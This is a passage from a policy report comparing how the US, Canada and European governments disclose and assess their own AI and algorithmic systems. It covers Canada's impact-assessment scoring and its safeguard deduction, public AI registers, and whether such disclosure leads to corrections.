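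An acting inspector general signed TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which emphasised that the office operates independently of the Treasury. VA's inspector general's office also had an acting head when senators asked it about Lavingia's contracts tool. This does not show that the dismissals caused the vacancies, because posts can fall vacant for many reasons. An acting head who wants the permanent job may be reluctant to criticise the administration that would fill it, but TIGTA's findings on the IRS show no obvious sign of such reluctance. GAO works for Congress, so the dismissals did not affect it directly.

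### Whether the lighter rules are an improvement

The administration defends the 2025 memos by arguing that agencies were adopting AI too slowly. Greg Barbaccia of OMB, quoted by the White House (2025), blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". He had a point about complexity, since the Federation of American Scientists had found that the AI guidance, added to existing purchasing rules, could be hard for agencies and suppliers to navigate. The new memo also changes less than its language suggests. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who has criticized how agencies have applied it, told FedScoop that it kept many of the earlier safeguards.

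A shorter form seems to get more answers. In 2024, agencies left blank the question of who developed a system in about a fifth of the cases where an answer was required, compared with under 3% in 2025. The share of blank answers about demographic characteristics fell from 57.6% to 34.5%. But the number of entries that named a characteristic fell from 65 to 36, so some of the new answers contain little information. Many of the changes also came from individual agencies. Across four questions, one agency supplied 89% of the new answers, and another accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared.

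The number of entries grew by 69% between 2024 and 2025, which fits the claim that adoption is speeding up, but some of that growth may come from better reporting. The IRS, for example, began 43 AI uses before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. Nobody has separated the effect of the lighter rules from that of better and cheaper AI.

The strongest argument against the lighter rules is that agencies decide which of their own systems need scrutiny, then have to disclose the least about those they exclude. In the inventory, agencies also report the benefits they expect from their AI, but the form does not require the benefits they have measured. Almost 45% of the 2025 answers about benefits mention efficiency in some form, and readers cannot check them. GAO (2026) also found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that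 experts had identified.

The remaining safeguards need people to carry them out. The IRS told GAO that one research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position can still truthfully report that it has a review process, even if its reviewers have too little time to challenge the AI's output.

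Some improvements would take little effort. Das and colleagues recommend giving every system a permanent identification number, keeping old answers visible, and distinguishing questions an agency left blank from those it no longer has to answer. They also want a specific reason whenever a system enters or leaves the high-impact category. Officials already have to write such a reason for their chief AI officer if the system is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses.

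## Canada's impact assessments and public AI registers in other countries

American agencies list their AI once a year, often after they have started using it. Canadian federal departments must assess an automated system before it affects anyone, by answering a questionnaire that produces a risk score. The score determines which safeguards are compulsory. But the department that wants the system answers the questions itself, and if it reports enough safeguards, it may no longer need a person to make the final decision.

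Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Secretariat is the department that supports the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the management of the civil service. The latest amendment, in June 2025, aimed to improve testing and make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

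### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies whether or not the technology is AI, and even if an officer makes the final decision. A fraud score, a summary of a claimant's file or a tool that filters job applicants' CVs is enough. An American agency could avoid the strictest rules by arguing that such an output is not "a principal basis" for its decision. That argument doesn't exempt a Canadian department from the questionnaire, though the department can still play down the system's effects in its answers.

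The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, because of the law that created the agency. It does not cover the armed forces either, because they are not legally a department, but it does cover the Department of National Defence. National security systems are exempt, but the government asks departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly, for example by using them on a new group of people. Research is exempt, but pilots that affect real people are covered. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government review board for an exception.

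The directive also excludes systems that only do calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. It should still have covered a Canadian Robodebt, because although Robodebt did little more than calculate, its averaging was not in the Australian statute and replaced an officer's judgement about the evidence. But Canadian officials who believed that averaging was lawful, as some Australian officials did, might have treated the system as a calculation and never opened the questionnaire. Departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage of any system the directive covers, which might have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had first recognised that the directive applied.

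### How the questionnaire produces a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer earns points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example of what it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether people could exploit the system |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain how it reaches its outputs |
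| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision it supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Whether the effects are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether it uses personal information |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | Whether there is an audit trail and a way to appeal |
| **All safeguard questions** | **41** | **77** | |

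The raw impact score is the risk points as a percentage of 169. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their available points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The result puts the system in one of four levels: level I (little or no impact) up to 25%, level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) above 75%.

Under the assessment's weights, severe effects alone cannot put a system in the high level. A system with every possible point for its effects on people and for the kind of decision, but none for anything else, would score 36% and fall in level II, though no real system would have that profile. Questions about data carry slightly more weight than questions about effects on people.

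Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for protection it can't confirm, but it is lenient for questions about risk. A department that does not know whether a supplier's algorithm will keep learning after installation gets the lower-risk score, even though not knowing is itself a reason to worry.

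### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the November 2024 draft of the latest amendment, set out these duties:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Tell people that a system makes or assists the decision | As level I | Also direct them to a published explanation | As level III |
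| Explanation | Publish how the system works in general | Also explain individual decisions that refuse a benefit or service or involve regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone, but staff check its quality and can override it | As level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister, a senior official | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board |

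The numbers of reviewers match those in the current Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

The individual explanation is probably the most useful of these duties to someone like Ms Adams, the claimant who lost her benefits because a risk-scoring tool mixed up her wages with a namesake's. Under the draft, her letter would have had to explain the principal factors behind the result and how officers used it. If the letter had mentioned wages from an employer she had never worked for, she could have spotted the error herself.

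### How a system moves from level III to level II

Suppose a department plans to use AI to assess applications for a disability benefit. The system's raw impact score is 55%, or about 93 of 169 points, which puts it in level III. The department has kept good records, consulted widely and set up an appeal process, so its safeguards earn 62 of 77 points, just over 80%. The tool therefore multiplies 55% by 0.85, which gives 46.75% and lowers the system to level II.

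The deduction is 15% of the raw score. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which Canada's public services and procurement department completed with an older version of the tool, shows a raw score of 54 points and a final score of 46. A flat deduction of 15 points would have left 39.

At level II, the system can refuse an application without a person reviewing it. An assistant deputy minister, rather than the deputy head, can approve the system. The notice to applicants no longer has to direct them to the published explanation, and staff no longer need recurring technical training. The department must still find a peer reviewer and explain refusals to applicants.

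The deduction gives departments a reason to build audit trails and appeal processes, which may protect people better than an overworked officer who approves whatever is on the screen. The Dutch probation service had a person make the final judgement in every assessment, and this did not uncover the swapped formulas. But a refusal harms the applicant just as much however thoroughly the department consulted beforehand. The deduction is also all or nothing, so a department with 61 safeguard points gets none of it and one with 62 gets the full 15%. Any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% could lose its human decision-maker because of the deduction.

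The same calculation can remove the requirement for peer review. A raw score of 29% falls in level II, but the deduction lowers it to 24.65%, which is level I. The project would then go ahead without an outside expert, whose first job would have been to check the department's own answers about its safeguards, which earned the deduction.

### Who checks the department's answers

The assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) shows how much these assessments leave to judgement. The department was building a prototype AI assistant for the staff who resolve federal employees' pay problems, many caused by the Phoenix payroll system. The assistant compares a case with the pay rules and recommends what to do, but the staff decide.

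PSPC said the decisions would have "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, although they concern whether employees receive the right pay. To support this answer, it cited possible efficiency savings from a later version. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because it expected the tool to relieve its own staff of tedious work, and it did not mention the employees waiting for their money. The prototype did use synthetic data rather than real cases, and the department could correct a mistaken payment later. But a scaled-up version would affect real pay, and the Impact area depends largely on answers like these.

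The form lists a team, "Human Capital Management – Data Modernization", as the respondent rather than a person. The current questionnaire asks for the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. That name gives MPs or auditors somebody to question, which the US inventories do not.

Peer reviewers are the main outside check. They first compare the department's answers with its documents and confirm the impact level. They are not supposed to move on to the data, the model, fairness and privacy until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, but the Government of Canada treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that the department must manage. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience.

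Reviewers may assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". Such a review could easily have missed OxRec's swapped formulas, which were only in the software. Reviewers also cannot stop a launch. The assistant deputy minister considers their report and the department's response, which can include reasons for rejecting the recommendations. But the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches, so a reviewer's objections may become public in time for somebody to act on them.

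Level I is the only level where no outside peer reviewer has to check a system's score, so a department that underestimates a system's risk can end up without that check. One Level I system manages the workload in employment insurance. The department scored it at 30 points under older rules, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, and that low rating may well be right.

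The Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for the evidence behind an answer. The November 2024 draft would also require an official to approve a summary of how the system meets the rules and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and each instance of a person overriding the system. Such a record would have shown the judge in the humanities grants case whether anyone had overruled ChatGPT.

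The 2023 text required departments to release source code that the government owned, with exceptions for sensitive systems. The draft weakened the rules in another respect by dropping this requirement, but it kept the government's right to bring in outside auditors to test a supplier's software.

People can't sue a department simply for breaking the directive, even if it treated them unfairly. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that directives are internal rules that give outsiders no rights, and that breaking one has administrative rather than judicial consequences. Courts can examine a directive indirectly when somebody challenges a particular decision. An applicant who received no explanation would therefore probably have to argue that the decision was unfair under general administrative law.

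### What Canada's AI register leaves out

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. The government describes it as a "minimum viable product", an early version meant to attract feedback. Officials assembled it from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. It covers many systems outside the directive.

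In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions. Das also led the comparison of the US inventories. The researchers counted the systems by user, supplier and stage of development, then classified what the descriptions covered under three headings: the judgement of staff, the organisation's rules and resources, and the algorithm's data and uncertainty. One researcher classified the entries first, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how consistently different readers would classify the same entry, so the results depend partly on the researchers' interpretation.

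They found that the entries focus on technical capabilities and efficiency. The register generally leaves out what staff decide for themselves, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. If Ms Adams's benefits office published an entry like this, she could learn the tool's name, its supplier and that it used wage records, but not whether caseworkers were free to ignore the score, whether anyone had taught them what "90% accurate" meant, or how often the tool matched wages to the wrong person.

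Some of these gaps exist because the form has fields for a system's capabilities, data sources and results, but none for training or appeals. For systems under the directive, the impact assessment may contain some of the missing information. Even when an entry describes training, the register cannot show whether it took place.

Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems are for internal use. A system that only officials use can still affect the public a great deal. Probation officers used OxRec, for example, so a register that sorted systems by their primary users would presumably count it as internal.

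### British, Dutch and European disclosure rules

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. It covers much of what Canada's register omits, including how people review the output, what training they need, how to appeal and the main risks. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but the Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

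The Dutch national register includes algorithms that are not AI, so a public body cannot leave out a tool like OxRec by arguing that it isn't AI. As one of its responses to the inspection of the probation service, the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) told parliament that the high-risk AI systems and other high-impact algorithms it uses have been in the register since the end of 2025. But according to the ministry's summary of that inspection, the service was already open about its use of risk tools. The service's failures were in testing and management, which a register entry does not fix.

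The EU AI Act goes further by making disclosure a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. Before using one, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, how people will supervise the system and what the public body will do if something goes wrong. It must notify the national regulator of the results and register its use of the system in an EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, which would probably include a reoffending score like OxRec.

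Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the legal right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the result. Canada's directive gives individuals no such legal right. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, examined the right in a study of legal remedies against AI decisions.

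Most of these rules have not yet taken effect. While an extension was under discussion, the European Commission noted that the duties for high-risk uses such as benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June the Council, which represents national governments, adopted amendments that moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Registration and the right to an explanation depend on a system counting as high-risk, so they are unlikely to have much effect before then either. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make most existing systems comply.

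European governments asked for more time partly because the detailed guidance was late, and it is hard for a public body to comply with rules for a category that has not been properly explained. But the delay means that a claimant refused a benefit in 2026 because of a high-risk system can't yet rely on the new duties.

### What registers around the world ask

Few countries require AI registers. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area. Only three reported a compulsory list of uses, and another ten had lists that agencies could choose to contribute to.

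Das and Guha (2026) cite these figures in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, which compares 8,368 records from 17 national and international sources covering 72 countries. The same system can appear in more than one source, so 8,368 is not a count of separate systems. Das and Guha grouped the registers' questions under 23 common subjects, such as the responsible organisation, the data and the supplier. For example, they treated "human review required" and "human intervention" as the same subject. They used GPT-5 to translate entries into English, which may have introduced some errors.

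Most registers collect a basic description of the system but rarely collect information about appeals, risks, the legal basis or outside evaluation, which someone would need to challenge a decision. Someone contesting a score would learn that the system exists and which office runs it, but usually not whether the office had the legal authority to use it or whether anyone independent had tested it.

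Das and Guha distinguish between registers that lack a field for some piece of information and registers where the field exists but is left blank. If a register has no field for appeals, the government has to change the form, but if most agencies leave an existing field blank, somebody has to make them fill it in. Adding fields does not guarantee more information, since registers that covered many subjects often had a lot of blanks.

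Registers covering the same country also overlapped only partly, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI a government uses. A country may have a long list because an office there collected entries thoroughly.

### Whether registers lead to corrections

Das, Tessono and colleagues warn that registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They examined what the entries contain rather than what happened after publication, so testing their warning would require looking for cases where someone used a register to get a problem fixed.

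In a modest example from the US Small Business Administration, the agency agreed to improve its reporting after its inspector general noticed that the fraud-flagging pilot was missing from its inventory. If the agency accepts that the pilot is high-impact, the change could also bring safeguards to the people whose loans the pilot flags. The inventory mattered because it gave the inspector general an official list to compare with what the agency was doing, but he learned about the pilot from inside the agency, not from the inventory.

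The OxRec case supports the critics. Its formula was public, and suspects' lawyers could see the score, yet the software used the wrong formula for seven years. The inspectors who found the error had access to the code and the expertise to check it. Most readers of a register lack both and cannot make an agency answer their questions.

The best effects of disclosure may be invisible. An official who has to publish an answer about appeals may realise there is no appeal process and create one. A Canadian team with 58 safeguard points has an incentive to add a few more before launch. In both cases, the public sees only the improved system. Canadian departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final version. If they always published the first version too, researchers could count how often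 a system gained a safeguard or changed level in between. They could also check whether a peer reviewer had asked for the change, and whether the department had improved the system or only its description.

Explaining a decision to the person it affects seems more likely to lead to corrections than listing the system publicly. Ms Adams would probably never search a register of 409 systems, and the entry would not contain her wages if she did. A letter explaining the decision would reach her when she had lost money and had a reason to read it closely, and she knows where she has worked better than any auditor does.
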